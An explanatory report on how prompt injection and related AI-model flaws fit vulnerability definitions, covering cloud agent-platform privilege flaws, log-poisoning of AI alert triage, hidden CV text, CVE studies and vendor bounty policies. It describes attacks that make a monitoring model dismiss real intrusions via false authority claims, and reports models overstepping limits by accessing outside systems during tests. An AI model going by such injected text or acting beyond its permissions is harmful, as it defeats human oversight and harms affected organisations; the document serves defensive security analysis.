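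The required permission rules out most attackers. According to The Hacker News (2026), the realistic attacker is a malicious insider or someone who has taken over a developer's account, rather than a stranger on the internet. Varonis calls the flaw critical, which is fair given what such a person could reach, but a company can infer little from that rating about how likely an attack was. Neither Varonis nor Google knew of a real attack.

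The weakness was a failure to isolate one bot's code from another's, a problem security engineers have dealt with for as long as strangers have shared computers. No model did anything unexpected. If Google had replaced every model with a fixed list of answers, an editor of one bot could still have taken over the rest. The policy this violated was an ordinary one, and customers could already set it in Google's own permission system by granting the right to edit a single bot. Varonis nevertheless presents the flaw as an example of how AI expands the attack surface, and the flaw's name suggests an agent that has turned on its owners.

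The platform's design did make the mistake easier to overlook. Permission to update "playbooks" sounds like permission to edit a script, so an administrator might give it to somebody who writes customer-service text. But a playbook could contain code, so anyone with the permission could run programs. Agent platforms often combine text and code in this way, so it is worth checking others for the same problem, but the problem is how companies label permissions and has nothing to do with learned behaviour.

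The vulnerability in Dialogflow was that an editor of one bot could use the permission to reach the others, which the product was supposed to prevent. An editor who used it to make their own bot ask for passwords would have abused authority that the company gave them, without exploiting a vulnerability.

As with false memories, cleaning up after an attack was harder than fixing the vulnerability. An attacker could restore the visible code while the altered system software kept running where the customer couldn't see it. Google's logs didn't record the alteration either. David C recommends logging enough to notice suspicious activity, including a system's tool calls, but customers couldn't do that in an environment that only Google controlled. Varonis and Google advise customers to look for suspicious past edits to playbooks, which might reveal who had the opportunity to attack but not what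 their code did.

### When the supplier sees no vulnerability

Varonis reported the Dialogflow flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first repair in April 2026 and finished in June. It responded differently to a comparable finding about Vertex AI, its platform for building and running models and agents, saying that its services were working as intended. According to the security news site BeyondMachines, researchers at XM Cyber had found two ways for users with few rights to take over the powerful accounts that Google's own services use. In one, a user with permission to update an agent could add code to its tools. In the other, someone with only a "Viewer" role could gain access to the whole project.

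This argument has some merit in the first case. Updating an agent includes updating its tools, which are code, so a user allowed to update an agent can be expected to run programs. But that user shouldn't get the authority of a more powerful account. It is much harder to see how giving a viewer project-wide access could be intended, whatever the documentation allows.

An earlier record from Google's own cloud also counts against the refusal. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-12952* describes a flaw in Dialogflow CX that let developers with a limited editing role use a service account's credentials, and so go from controlling one agent to controlling a project. The record classes the flaw as improper privilege management, a conventional weakness, and the Vertex AI paths lead to much the same result. "Working as intended" means that Google's programmers made no mistake, but under the CVE rules an insecure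 default can be a vulnerability even without one.

Microsoft has been more open about a case in its own software, where it could have cited the documentation in its defence. AutoGen Studio is an interface for trying out teams of agents, usually on a developer's own computer. Programs often trust requests from the computer they run on, assuming that its owner sent them. Microsoft showed that this assumption fails once an agent on the computer can browse the web, because a hostile page can use the agent to reach those programs and run code. Microsoft notes that the documentation clearly says the tool is meant for experiments. That would help its case under the CVE rule on defaults, though opening a web page is a natural part of experimenting with a browsing agent.

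The model does matter here, because the agent has to act on something in the page. It also matters in a flaw that GitLab's staff found and GitLab fixed in October 2026. According to CIRCL, a logged-in user could insert content into an agent's instructions and trigger commands that GitLab attributed to someone else. The model followed the wrong person's words, but the software that assembled the conversation had failed to track who wrote them, and it also attributed the resulting commands to the wrong person.

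### How much each case depends on the model

A model that never followed a stranger's instructions would have prevented the Azure DevOps leak. It would also have stopped the known attack on `python_repl`, but approval would still have depended on the model's choice, so the model could have skipped it by mistake, even with no attacker. The memory and Dialogflow flaws would have remained. The Azure DevOps leak depends most on learned behaviour, and nobody has a complete repair for it that keeps all of the agent's usefulness.

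| Component and case | Policy that the attack breaks | Role of the model | Available fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool authorisation: Strands `python_repl` | No code runs until the operator approves it | Switches off the approval when hostile text prompts it to | Let only the operator change the setting (version 0.8.5) |
| Tool authorisation: Azure DevOps | A person who can write in one project may not read the reviewer's others | Follows hidden instructions, using the reviewer's permissions | Restrict the agent to the project under review; marking outside text helps only partly |
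| Memory: Strands memory tools | One customer may not read or change another's memories | Fills in the label that the attacker asks for | Upgrade to version 0.8.3, then look for false memories already stored |
| Orchestration: Dialogflow CX | A person who edits one bot may not control the others | None in the takeover itself | Isolate each bot's code; Google finished its repairs in June 2026 |

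## Systems in which the model's decision is what needs protecting

Blocking outside links or narrowing an agent's access stops a misled model from doing damage through its tools, but it doesn't help when the customer bought the product for the model's judgement. A model that sorts security alerts or scores job applicants can do serious harm by giving the wrong answer, even without access to tools or secrets.

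How much harm the model's decision can do depends on *decision allocation*, the division of decisions among the model, fixed code and people. In a company's security monitoring, for example, fixed code might log every login and web request and raise an alert when one matches a known pattern. A model then decides which alerts are false alarms, and a person decides whether to disconnect a computer. The company could instead have the code send every alert about an administrator's account straight to a person, or let the model disconnect computers itself. Fixed code is predictable but can't judge situations nobody foresaw, and people can judge them but are slow. Companies therefore like to have a model sort the alerts between the code and the people.

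### An analyst that reads what intruders write

Thacker describes a hypothetical AI security analyst that sorts alerts. An intruder puts text in the logs that gets it to ignore a real attack. Thacker points out that having a person review every alert would defeat the purpose of the product, and he sees no other control to add. He advises developers to improve the prompt, the filters and the model's training, and then "accept the risk".

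Intruders can easily get text to such a model. Someone attacking a website chooses which address to request and which username to try, and the server logs both. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested how much this helps an attacker. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, sets of 200 synthetic log entries. In each set, 120 entries recorded an attack, and the researchers added text aimed at the model to all of them. The model had no tools and could only label an entry, summarise it or recommend a response.

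The added text worked best when it falsely claimed the authority of the company's security staff or imitated the end of the log followed by a verdict that nothing was wrong.

| Defence | Attacks labelled harmless after a false claim of authority | Summaries that accepted a forged verdict or hid the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% |
| Mark log fields as untrusted data | 15% | 75% |
| Mark fields and filter suspicious phrases | 22% | 27% |
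| Mark fields and allow only set answers | 33% | 38% |

Restricting the model to a fixed set of answers still left a third of the labels wrong. Pandey and Bhujang explain that this defence acts after the model has taken the false claim into account. The misleading summaries are more worrying because they almost always omitted the attack or played it down rather than stating that it was harmless. A program that checked only for false verdicts would have missed nearly all of them.

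In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, Seymour adds that attackers can send security agents on decoy investigations or stop them from reaching any conclusion.

The company's security team has authority over which alerts to close and has delegated some of that authority to the model. The intruder has no such authority, but the model has to base its verdict on what the intruder did, so the policy can't forbid intruders from influencing the verdict. A workable policy is that the model must treat an intruder's text only as evidence about the intruder. If an intruder falsely claims that the security team has approved the traffic, and the model accepts the claim as the team's word, that violates the policy.

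### Applicants who hide text in their CVs

In David C's recruiting example, the employer has the authority to decide whom to interview and lets a model make the first selection. Applicants are supposed to influence that selection, since a system that ignored their CVs would be useless. They may do so by describing their qualifications to the recruiter, but not by setting their own score. An applicant who adds hidden text instructing the model to approve them clearly breaks this policy.

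One way to test whether an influence on the model's decision is legitimate is to ask whether the person responsible for the decision would accept it if they knew about it. A recruiter would accept a candidate scoring higher for describing their experience more clearly, but not for hiding a line of white text in their résumé.

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 CVs collected by the recruiting company hireEZ. About 1% contained hidden text meant to influence the screening, and over 90% of those had no explicit instructions. Instead, applicants hid lists of skills or made-up experience, for example in type too small to read. This may not all be prompt injection, since some of it may have been aimed at older software that counts keywords. The study counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many of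 these applicants got an interview. *ResumeShield*, a test set by Barach (2026), counts an attack as successful only if it changes the screening outcome, which is the right measure when the decision is what needs protecting.

Separating instructions from data wouldn't be enough to protect against hidden lists of skills, because the model may correctly treat such a list as data about the candidate and still give too high a score. However, the software that extracts text from the CV has a conventional flaw, because it gives the model words that a recruiter can't read. One of the detectors built by Zhang and colleagues compares the extracted text with an image of the page, and hireEZ now uses it in its products. A supplier could also give the model only what is visible on the page. With either repair, applicants could still lie in visible text, but that would deceive a human reader too, and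 employers already deal with it by checking references.

### Ordinary errors and errors on demand

A model that rejects a good candidate or misses an unusual attack has made an ordinary error. An operator can measure how often this happens and plan for it. If a model misses 2% of attacks in testing, the operator can expect it to miss about 20 in 1,000 similar attacks and arrange other defences accordingly. But an intruder who knows what text misleads the model can make it miss nearly every attack, and the average from testing is then a poor guide to the risk.

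In March 2020, before language models were common in products, CERT/CC published a note on how attackers can manipulate a classifier's decisions. When a neural network trained in the usual way labels an input correctly, an attacker can find a slightly different input that the network gives a wrong label of the attacker's choosing. CERT/CC called this a vulnerability in the training algorithm and knew of no practical solution. It also warned that security tools are especially exposed because they are built to examine hostile input.

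Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, suggest that such a flaw could fit the definition of a vulnerability if an acceptable rate of false alarms or missed detections is treated as a security policy. An attacker breaks that policy by repeatedly supplying inputs that would otherwise be rare. Spring and colleagues admit that analysts find policies based on probabilities hard to reason about. A single missed attack doesn't break such a policy, so a finder has to show that an attacker can raise the error rate at will.

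The best way to show this is to test the same inputs with and without the attacker's addition. Pandey and Bhujang's experiment includes a rough version of this comparison. Plain commands to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack labelled harmless, so the model could recognise the attacks in its logs. The false claims of authority therefore probably caused most of the 82 misses out of 120. The comparison is imperfect because an obvious command may itself make an entry look more suspicious.

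In one respect, hiding an intrusion is also harder than stealing a file, because a thief needs only one email to work, while an intruder may set off several alerts and have to suppress them all. If each of five alerts had an independent 68% chance of being dismissed, all five would be dismissed about 15% of the time (0.68⁵). If each alert's chance were only 15%, the chance of all five being dismissed would be about 1 in 13,000. Real alerts aren't independent, because text that misleads the model once will often mislead it again. And if the model writes one summary of all five alerts, the intruder may need to mislead it only once.

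### When a fooled detector is a vulnerability

Under the CVE rule on detection bypass, getting past an imperfect detector usually isn't a vulnerability. The CVE Program's 2024 version made an exception for a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails, while the version in force since August 2026 makes one for a specific flaw in the detector's implementation. An intruder who disguises an attack as ordinary traffic has found a limit of the detector. In Pandey and Bhujang's logs, the evidence of the attack was undisguised, but the model disregarded it because of a claim that any outsider could make. The same kind of claim worked with many different attacks. A CVE Numbering Authority could reasonably call that a specific flaw, particularly if the product doesn't mark log fields as untrusted. Marking them is simple and cut the success rate from 68% to 15%. The remaining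 15% would be harder to call a specific flaw.

The rule causes less trouble when a learned detector controls access. The CVE Program's *Windows Hello Spoofing Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in the part of Windows that lets people sign in with their face or fingerprint. Altered input could fool its recognition, so an attacker at the computer could pass as someone else. Microsoft assigned the identifier, listed the affected versions and released a fix. It classified the flaw under MITRE's *CWE-1039*, which covers recognition systems whose mistakes lead to wrong security decisions and lists automated cyber defence among the technologies at risk. Spring and colleagues mention an earlier case in Apple's Face ID, which Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Both flaws were recognition errors, yet both received ordinary identifiers, probably because a false match immediately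 gives the attacker access, whereas a missed alert only leaves the attacker with access they already had.

Microsoft's 2023 post on severity applies a different test to altered inputs. It requires a clear change to a valid input that "consistently leads to incorrect outputs" and has a demonstrable security impact. A false claim added to a log entry is a clear change, and a missed intrusion is a security impact. But the post doesn't say how often an attack must work to count as consistent. Pandey and Bhujang set the model to choose the most likely word every time, which makes its answers nearly repeatable. Their attack worked on about 18 of the 120 entries (15%) and would probably work on those 18 again. A finder could therefore honestly call the attack consistent for those entries and unreliable overall.

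The undated table that Microsoft uses to grade reports has a stricter impact requirement. An altered input counts as a security flaw only if it lets the attacker take another user's data or perform privileged actions on another user's behalf. If the input only influences the output, Microsoft treats it as a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately. The 2023 post, by contrast, gives a higher severity to manipulated responses that affect decisions about other users. An attack on an analyst that closes alerts itself might qualify under the table, since closing an alert is arguably a privileged action, but an attack on one that only recommends closing them might not, even if the security team nearly always follows its advice.

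The same table rates poisoned training data as critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users. Corrupting a recruiting model through its training data would therefore be a critical vulnerability, while getting the same decision with a hidden line in a CV may count only as a content issue. Poisoning can affect every later decision, which is some reason to rate it as more severe. But it doesn't justify putting the hidden line in a different category, because an applicant who loses an interview is harmed in the same way by either attack.

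### Whether the allocation itself is the flaw

Stickers that cause an image classifier to make errors become dangerous when someone uses the classifier to steer a car. Spring and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a vulnerability depends on both the system and where people deploy it. Under CERT/CC's definition, design decisions can also cause vulnerabilities, so letting a model make a decision can cause one. It is reasonable to call that design choice a flaw only if the supplier could have divided the work more safely and still sold a useful product.

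Thacker is right that no design can guarantee that a model never misses an attack, but a supplier can limit which alerts the model may dismiss. It could let the model raise new alerts but not close any that fixed code has raised. Hostile text could then make the model useless, but the customer would be no worse protected than before it bought the product. People would still have to review every alert from the fixed code, which is the work most customers want to avoid. A compromise is to let the model close minor alerts and send the dangerous ones to a person. Pandey and Bhujang suggest a similar limit for recommended responses, under which the model could advise doing nothing only if a program can check the evidence for that advice. If a supplier lets the model close any alert by default and offers no such limits, it's fair to call that a design vulnerability.

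The supplier may reply that this is a business risk the customer accepted. Spring and colleagues agree that owners can decide a system is valuable enough to be worth its flaws. This is a good reply if the customer knew the risk, which would require figures for how the model performs under attack. A supplier that advertises only average accuracy hasn't given customers enough information to accept that risk.

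Even an informed customer can accept a risk only for themselves. A company that buys an AI security analyst will suffer much of the harm from a missed intrusion, but its own customers may suffer too. In recruiting, an applicant who hides text in an application may take the place of an honest one, who never agreed to the risk and will probably never learn why they were rejected. A customer's acceptance is a reason not to demand an immediate repair, but the flaw remains, and other customers need to know about it because they may decide differently.

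### What a person's approval can repair

Approval helps most when the person examines the evidence directly and reviews the decisions an attacker would want to change. This already happens to some extent in recruiting, where the recruiter interviews the candidates the model selects and may catch someone who got through on hidden text. The interview protects the employer from a bad hire, but it doesn't help the applicant just below the cut-off, whom no person considered.

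In security monitoring, reviewers usually investigate the alerts that the model passes on, so they can miss an intruder whose alerts it dismisses. Checking a random sample of dismissed alerts would help. If an intrusion produced 20 dismissed alerts and reviewers check 5% of all dismissed alerts, they have about a 64% chance of drawing at least one from the intrusion (1 − 0.95²⁰), though they still have to recognise it. Because the sample is random, the intruder can't reduce that chance by writing something more persuasive to the model.

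If the reviewer reads only the model's summary, requiring approval mostly moves the flaw to the reviewer, who nominally makes the decision but relies on an account the intruder has influenced. The reviewer may also approve out of habit, as most of the paid testers did in Anthropic's study of permission requests. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the specific log fields it relied on whenever it judges something harmless, so the reviewer would at least know where to look.

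MITRE suggests bringing in a person or a fallback program when the model's confidence is abnormally high or low. This is sensible for ordinary errors, many of which occur when confidence is low, but it is less dependable against an attacker, because a false claim of authority may change the model's decision without lowering its confidence.

### Harm without an attacker

A recruiting model can also treat applicants unfairly when nobody has manipulated it. Spring and colleagues leave fairness outside the scope of security, which seems right because there is no attacker to keep out. The employer still has to correct the model, and the harm may be greater than any that a hidden line in a CV could cause.

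It is harder to say what counts as a vulnerability when the model itself does what an intruder would do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic attributes their behaviour to biased reasoning about whether their surroundings were real, and to recklessness in pursuing their tasks.

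The affected organisations suffered real security breaches, and the faulty configuration was a weakness that someone had to repair. But no outsider had exploited the models' recklessness, so it fits the first half of the CVE definition badly. The second half requires only behaviour that permits a policy violation. Stretching it to cover these cases would also bring in any model that breaks a rule by mistake, and defenders could no longer tell from the word "vulnerability" whether there was an attack to prevent. The classification would change if an outsider could deliberately cause the same recklessness, for instance by convincing a model that a real system was a simulation.

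## What studies of vulnerability records have found

Several groups of researchers have searched public vulnerability databases to find out how often a learned model plays a real part in a vulnerability. Their counts range from 11 records to more than 6,000, mostly because they counted different things.

### Flaws that need a model

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest definition. It counts a vulnerability as "LLM-in-the-loop" only if a language model's action triggers it. The model may write something that other software runs, choose a tool or fill in the tool's details, or produce output that the surrounding software displays or interprets unsafely.

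Ma and colleagues call a flaw in the same kind of software an "LLM-ecosystem" vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it without the model doing anything. Their example is a flaw in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for language models. Opening a malicious model file ran the attacker's code before the model generated any text.

By this test, the approval bypass in Amazon's `python_repl` tool counts as in the loop, but the takeover of Dialogflow bots does not. The Strands memory flaw would also count, even though the model only did what its user asked. The definition therefore describes how an exploit works, but not whether the model or the software around it is at fault.

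To find such flaws, the researchers searched NVD, GitHub's advisory database and OSV for records affecting any of the 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. Only records that named one of these components as the affected product counted, and removing duplicates left 2,888. The records don't reliably show whether an exploit needs a model, so five security researchers reviewed the descriptions, demonstration exploits, discussions and patches by hand. Each labelled the records independently before discussing disagreements with the others. They kept doubtful cases out of the in-the-loop group.

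Of the 2,888 records, 116 were related to language models, and 41 of those met the definition. That is 1.4% of all the records and 35% of those related to language models. The second figure is more informative because Huntr's list includes general computing frameworks whose flaws nobody would expect to involve a language model.

### Five ways for a model to take part

| What happens in the exploit | Records | Example of an affected product |
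|---|---|---|
| Software runs code or an expression that the model wrote | 20 | LangChain's tool for solving maths problems |
| A database runs a query that the model wrote | 7 | LlamaIndex |
| The model chooses a tool or fills in its details | 7 | A server that converts files to Markdown for agents |
| An application displays the model's output unsafely | 4 | ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface |
| Software parses the model's output or passes it on unsafely | 3 | vLLM, a program that runs models |

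Most of these vulnerabilities are old flaws with a model added in the middle, and MITRE similarly compares them to second-order SQL injection. Four ordinary types of injection account for 65.9% of the 41 records. EchoLeak would fit the fourth category, but the search covered only open-source components, so it couldn't have found a flaw in Copilot. The five categories have no obvious place for attacks that aim to change a model's classification, such as how it sorts security alerts.

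Just over half of the 41 records (51.2%) are rated critical, the highest severity. This share is larger than in the comparison groups, but the paper's abstract and body give different figures for the gap. The abstract gives 15.5% for LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities and 30.3% for conventional ones, while the body gives 28.8% and 35.1%. The body also gives 15.5 as a difference in repair rates, so the abstract may contain a copying mistake. Until someone corrects the paper, it is safer to rely only on the direction of the difference.

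Even the 51.2% is based on 21 records, and severity ratings vary with who assigns them. For example, Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, but NVD did not. The high share probably reflects what developers connect to models more than the models themselves. In about half of the cases the attacker can run code, which tends to be scored high whether or not a model is involved.

### Repairing them automatically

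Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI tools can repair these flaws, using 20 combinations of five repair tools and four models. They counted a repair only if the program still built, the patch blocked every test attack, and the normal features still worked.

On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the in-the-loop vulnerabilities they attempted, 10.8 percentage points lower than their rate for LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities. Across all attempts, they fixed about 34% of the flaws in which software ran the model's code, but only 8% to 12% of those involving queries, tools or display. The rate was highest for parsing flaws, at 55%, but there were only three of these, too few to support a general conclusion.

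The models in this test, such as GPT-5.2-Codex, are no longer the best available, so the success rates are probably out of date. The gap may also be shrinking, since the best combination repaired 22 of the 41 in-the-loop flaws (54%) and 56% of the others. Part of the average gap reflects other differences between the two groups. The odds of repairing an in-the-loop flaw were 0.58 times the odds for the other group (1 would mean no difference), but 0.78 times after the researchers adjusted for all the factors they considered, including programming language, severity and year.

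The correct patches were larger for in-the-loop flaws, with a median of 43 changed lines against 14. The most common kind of failed patch kept the program working but left an attack open. In the LlamaIndex case, a query written by the model could create files on the computer. One repair tool blocked any query containing a dangerous word like "attach", even if the query was harmless. The human developers had instead set the database to refuse the dangerous operation, however the query was worded.

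The tests replayed fixed malicious outputs instead of trying to fool a live model, so they measured only whether the surrounding code was safe. Developers had fixed all 41 flaws by patching that code, which fits Thacker's view that the bug to report is usually in what the system does with the model's output. However, the choice of sample made this result almost inevitable, because records for open-source software mostly describe things that its maintainers can patch, and nobody has a patch for a model's tendency to follow instructions from untrusted sources.

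### Eleven records in 1,229

The share is even smaller in an older dataset, LLMSCBench. Under the same definition, 11 of its 1,229 vulnerabilities (0.9%) need a model in the exploit.

The count of 1,229 vulnerabilities is high largely because of how the dataset was built. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, started with 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and programs. They listed the libraries those applications use, then the libraries those libraries use, and so on until they reached packages with no further dependencies. This produced 8,862 libraries, and the vulnerabilities are the CVE records they found for them.

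An application that calls a model also needs plenty of software unrelated to models, and the total includes all of that software's flaws. Some of the records date from 2008, long before anyone sold a product built on a large language model. The figure of 11 in 1,229 is a good reason not to call every flaw in an AI project an "AI vulnerability". It is not an estimate of how many flaws in AI applications depend on the model, because the 1,229 records describe the libraries those applications are built on.

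### Wider definitions and larger numbers

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a language-model system to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: unrelated to AI, conventional flaws in the AI supply chain, and "adversarial AI". The system then matched the records in the last group to NIST's taxonomy of attacks. It used an actor-critic design, in which one part proposes an answer and another criticises it.

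About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Conventional supply-chain flaws made up 1.05% of all records, and adversarial flaws made up 0.52%, or about 670 records. The adversarial group is a third of the AI-related records, close to the 35% in the Huntr sample. The match is partly coincidental, because NIST's taxonomy covers attacks on all kinds of learned models, whether or not the exploit needs a language model.

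Such rare categories are hard to count automatically. If the system wrongly put one unrelated record in 200 into the adversarial group, that would add about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the total it reported. Maugeri found that disclosures with adversarial implications picked up from 2024, and this trend is more believable than the exact share. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reported that, as of September 2022, only one known record in NVD discussed a vulnerability in a machine-learning model, the Proofpoint spam filter that outsiders could copy.

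Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, found a much higher share by starting with a narrower set of products. They searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for words such as "gpt" and "langchain" and found 295. They excluded 35 that affected packages unrelated to language models and drew a random sample of 100 from the rest. Two of the researchers sorted the sample using OWASP's 2025 list of risks and could place an advisory under several. They assigned 44 to supply chain, 20 to excessive agency and 18 to prompt injection.

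Prompt injection features in nearly a fifth of these advisories. This is compatible with the 1.4% from Huntr, because this sample excluded unrelated packages from the start and OWASP's categories describe how a system is exposed, whether or not the exploit strictly needs a model. The advisories' CWE labels show little of this. The most frequent labels among the 295 were code injection, command injection and unsafe loading of data, and Shifat and colleagues found no new type of weakness specific to language models. They also point out that an advisory has no field for whether a model is involved, so anyone who wants a count has to read the records, search for keywords or rely on a classifier.

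Among the broader studies, Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 6,086 AI-related CVEs, 363 of which it classes as concerning agents, and *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) covers 529 vulnerabilities in 77 projects. These counts are reasonable for a company estimating how much patching its AI software will need, because that doesn't depend on whether a model takes part in the exploit. However, Trend Micro sells security products, so it has some interest in a large total.

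### Records that cite CWE-1427

Counting labels would be quicker if suppliers used them consistently. In early December 2026, CIRCL's database had 32 records labelled CWE-1427, MITRE's entry for badly constructed prompts, up from 19 in mid-October. The newest dated from 3 December.

Some of that growth is spurious. Two of ten records published since 20 October describe flaws that involve no language model. One is IBM's library-loading bug. The other is in a Johnson Controls installer, which an attacker can cause to load the wrong file. Here too, the supplier probably meant CWE-427. A third record, for an editor called Lavish, carries CWE-1427 along with three conventional labels. Any website could use the editor to send text to the user's AI agent, but it could also read the user's files directly, without a model.

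The label also misses many flaws that belong with the rest. EchoLeak and the Mattermost leak, for example, have other labels. Most of the 41 in-the-loop records have conventional ones, and some of the records predate CWE-1427. The choice of label can also be arbitrary. Amazon classified the proxy flaw in its Strands tools as incorrect authorization. In October 2026 it disclosed a similar flaw, which let the model switch off the masking of passwords and keys in another Strands tool, and filed it under CWE-1427.

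A few organisations can also change the total by themselves. VulnCheck, a security company that assigns CVE identifiers, filed four of the ten recent records. If it started labelling records differently, the number of flaws would appear to change.

### Why few records don't mean few flaws

A flaw appears in these counts only if someone finds it, reports it, gets an identifier for it and describes it well enough for a researcher to recognise it. If half the remaining flaws were lost at each of these four steps, one in sixteen would be counted. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they surely differ between products.

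Vulnerability records probably cover open-source software best, because outsiders can read the code and maintainers have to tell users to upgrade. Studies that rely on open-source software are much less informative about hosted assistants, whose flaws may or may not get a record. The flaw in Kiro Web got one, but SalesBleed did not. Assistants that companies build for their own staff never appear in the records, because the CVE rules exclude them.

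Flaws in models themselves are even less likely to get a record, because a supplier that shares NVIDIA's view will rarely file one. The alternatives to CVE are limited. The AI Vulnerability Database, an open-source collection, listed five reports from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The LLMSCBench study found no standard public source of risks in models and applications, so it used user discussions instead. It found 325 issues for models and 50 for applications, but its search terms included bias and misinformation as well as security.

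Participants in a workshop described in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* thought that AI vulnerabilities attract unusual attention, which discourages companies from disclosing them and even from learning about them. People who find a vulnerability may also have nowhere to report it, since only 64% of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied have a disclosure channel.

A record also doesn't show how many people a flaw affects. One flaw in a popular library can matter more than a hundred in programs with few users. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* identifies 63,243 publicly deployed applications affected by remotely exploitable flaws, from a set of only 529 records.

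The counts are also weak evidence about whether models themselves can be vulnerable. A CVE Numbering Authority that thinks flaws belong to applications will record them that way, so a researcher who reads its records will find that most flaws are in applications.

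## Which reports vendors accept, and how disclosure works

A flaw in a hosted assistant usually enters the public record only if someone reports it and the supplier takes the report seriously. Many suppliers publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how to report a flaw and what testing they allow. Some also run a bug bounty, which pays for reports that qualify. These policies and bounty rules are the closest suppliers come to an official position on whether prompt injection is a vulnerability, although suppliers often have reasons for refusing to pay that are unrelated to how they define a vulnerability.

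### What 264 vendors accept

The widest survey of such policies is the Edinburgh study of 264 AI vendors. Piao and colleagues took the vendors from the research company Gartner's product lists in nine AI-related categories. They included makers of models, applications and development tools, but excluded companies that only put a chatbot on their website. They then searched the main bounty platforms, the standard file where websites list a security contact, and the rest of the web for each vendor's policy.

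The researchers found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the vendors (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without rewards, and the remaining 8% offered little more than an email address. The researchers may have missed some channels, but anyone trying to report a flaw would probably miss the same ones. Only 8% of model makers had no channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms.

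Just 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers split the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To check the method, two of them independently sorted the same 100 passages, and their results agreed closely. The team also counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
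| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

These counts are very small. If two of the ten acceptances of prompt injection had been exclusions, the acceptance rate would be 57% instead of 71%. The counts also cover only the minority of vendors that chose to write about AI flaws, and most of those vendors make models. A vendor that accepts only injections that alter a victim's account counts the same as one that accepts any injection.

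Vendors accept flaws most consistently when the policy names the security property at stake, such as access to data. Piao and colleagues think this supports the outcome-based view. It does to some extent, but the wording of the categories makes the result likely. No vendor would exclude unauthorized access to customer data from its policy, whereas "prompt injection" covers outcomes ranging from a flattering summary to a stolen contract.

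The study calls 115 vendors "silent" about AI flaws and 103 "restrictive". "Restrictive" is rather harsh, since 96 of the 103 have no reporting channel and only seven explicitly refuse AI reports. Silence doesn't always mean refusal. The policy of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, doesn't mention AI flaws, but the company has fixed one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

### Why vendors turn reports away

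| Reason for excluding a flaw | Vendors that gave it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too little demonstrated impact | 8 | Asana |
| The model behaved as expected | 7 | Skyscanner |
| The behaviour isn't reliably reproducible | 5 | Meta |
| The risk is low enough to accept | 4 | GitHub |
| Nobody can patch it directly | 2 | OpenAI |

Only the first of these reasons clearly matches the CVE rules, under which behaviour with no security impact isn't a vulnerability. Expected behaviour can still be insecure, such as when an assistant sends files without approval by default. Poor reproducibility makes a flaw harder to prove. GitHub calls its decision a trade-off between security and usability, which is a judgement about whether to accept a risk and so presupposes that the risk exists. The last reason conflicts with the CVE rule that a flaw should get an identifier whether or not a fix exists.

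In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain in more detail why Google excludes jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its harm to others is hard to assess. They add that jailbreaks are hard to tell apart, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a bug, and that a model may have infinitely many, so stopping them all may be infeasible. The last two reasons are mostly about the difficulty of running a fair bounty, rather than whether a jailbreak has a victim.

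### The rules of four large suppliers

Google opened a separate reward programme for its AI products in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. In March 2026, OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty to its existing bounty for security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has a public bounty, with terms dated May 2026, and a second programme for jailbreaks. Microsoft has a bounty for its consumer Copilot products (Miyashita and Eckert, 2025, *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program*) and grades AI reports with its own severity table.

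| Supplier | A hostile web page makes an agent leak its user's file | A user gets a model to write forbidden content |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Eligible, as theft of data | Excluded, but people can report it through the product |
| OpenAI | Eligible if it works at least half the time | Excluded, apart from occasional private campaigns |
| Microsoft | A security flaw, because the attacker takes another user's data | A content issue, which Microsoft assesses separately |
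| Anthropic | Not mentioned in the public terms | Excluded from the public bounty, but the second programme pays for some jailbreaks |

The four vendors agree fairly well, except that Anthropic doesn't address the first case. They treat an attack as a security matter, or something close to one, when it harms someone other than the attacker.

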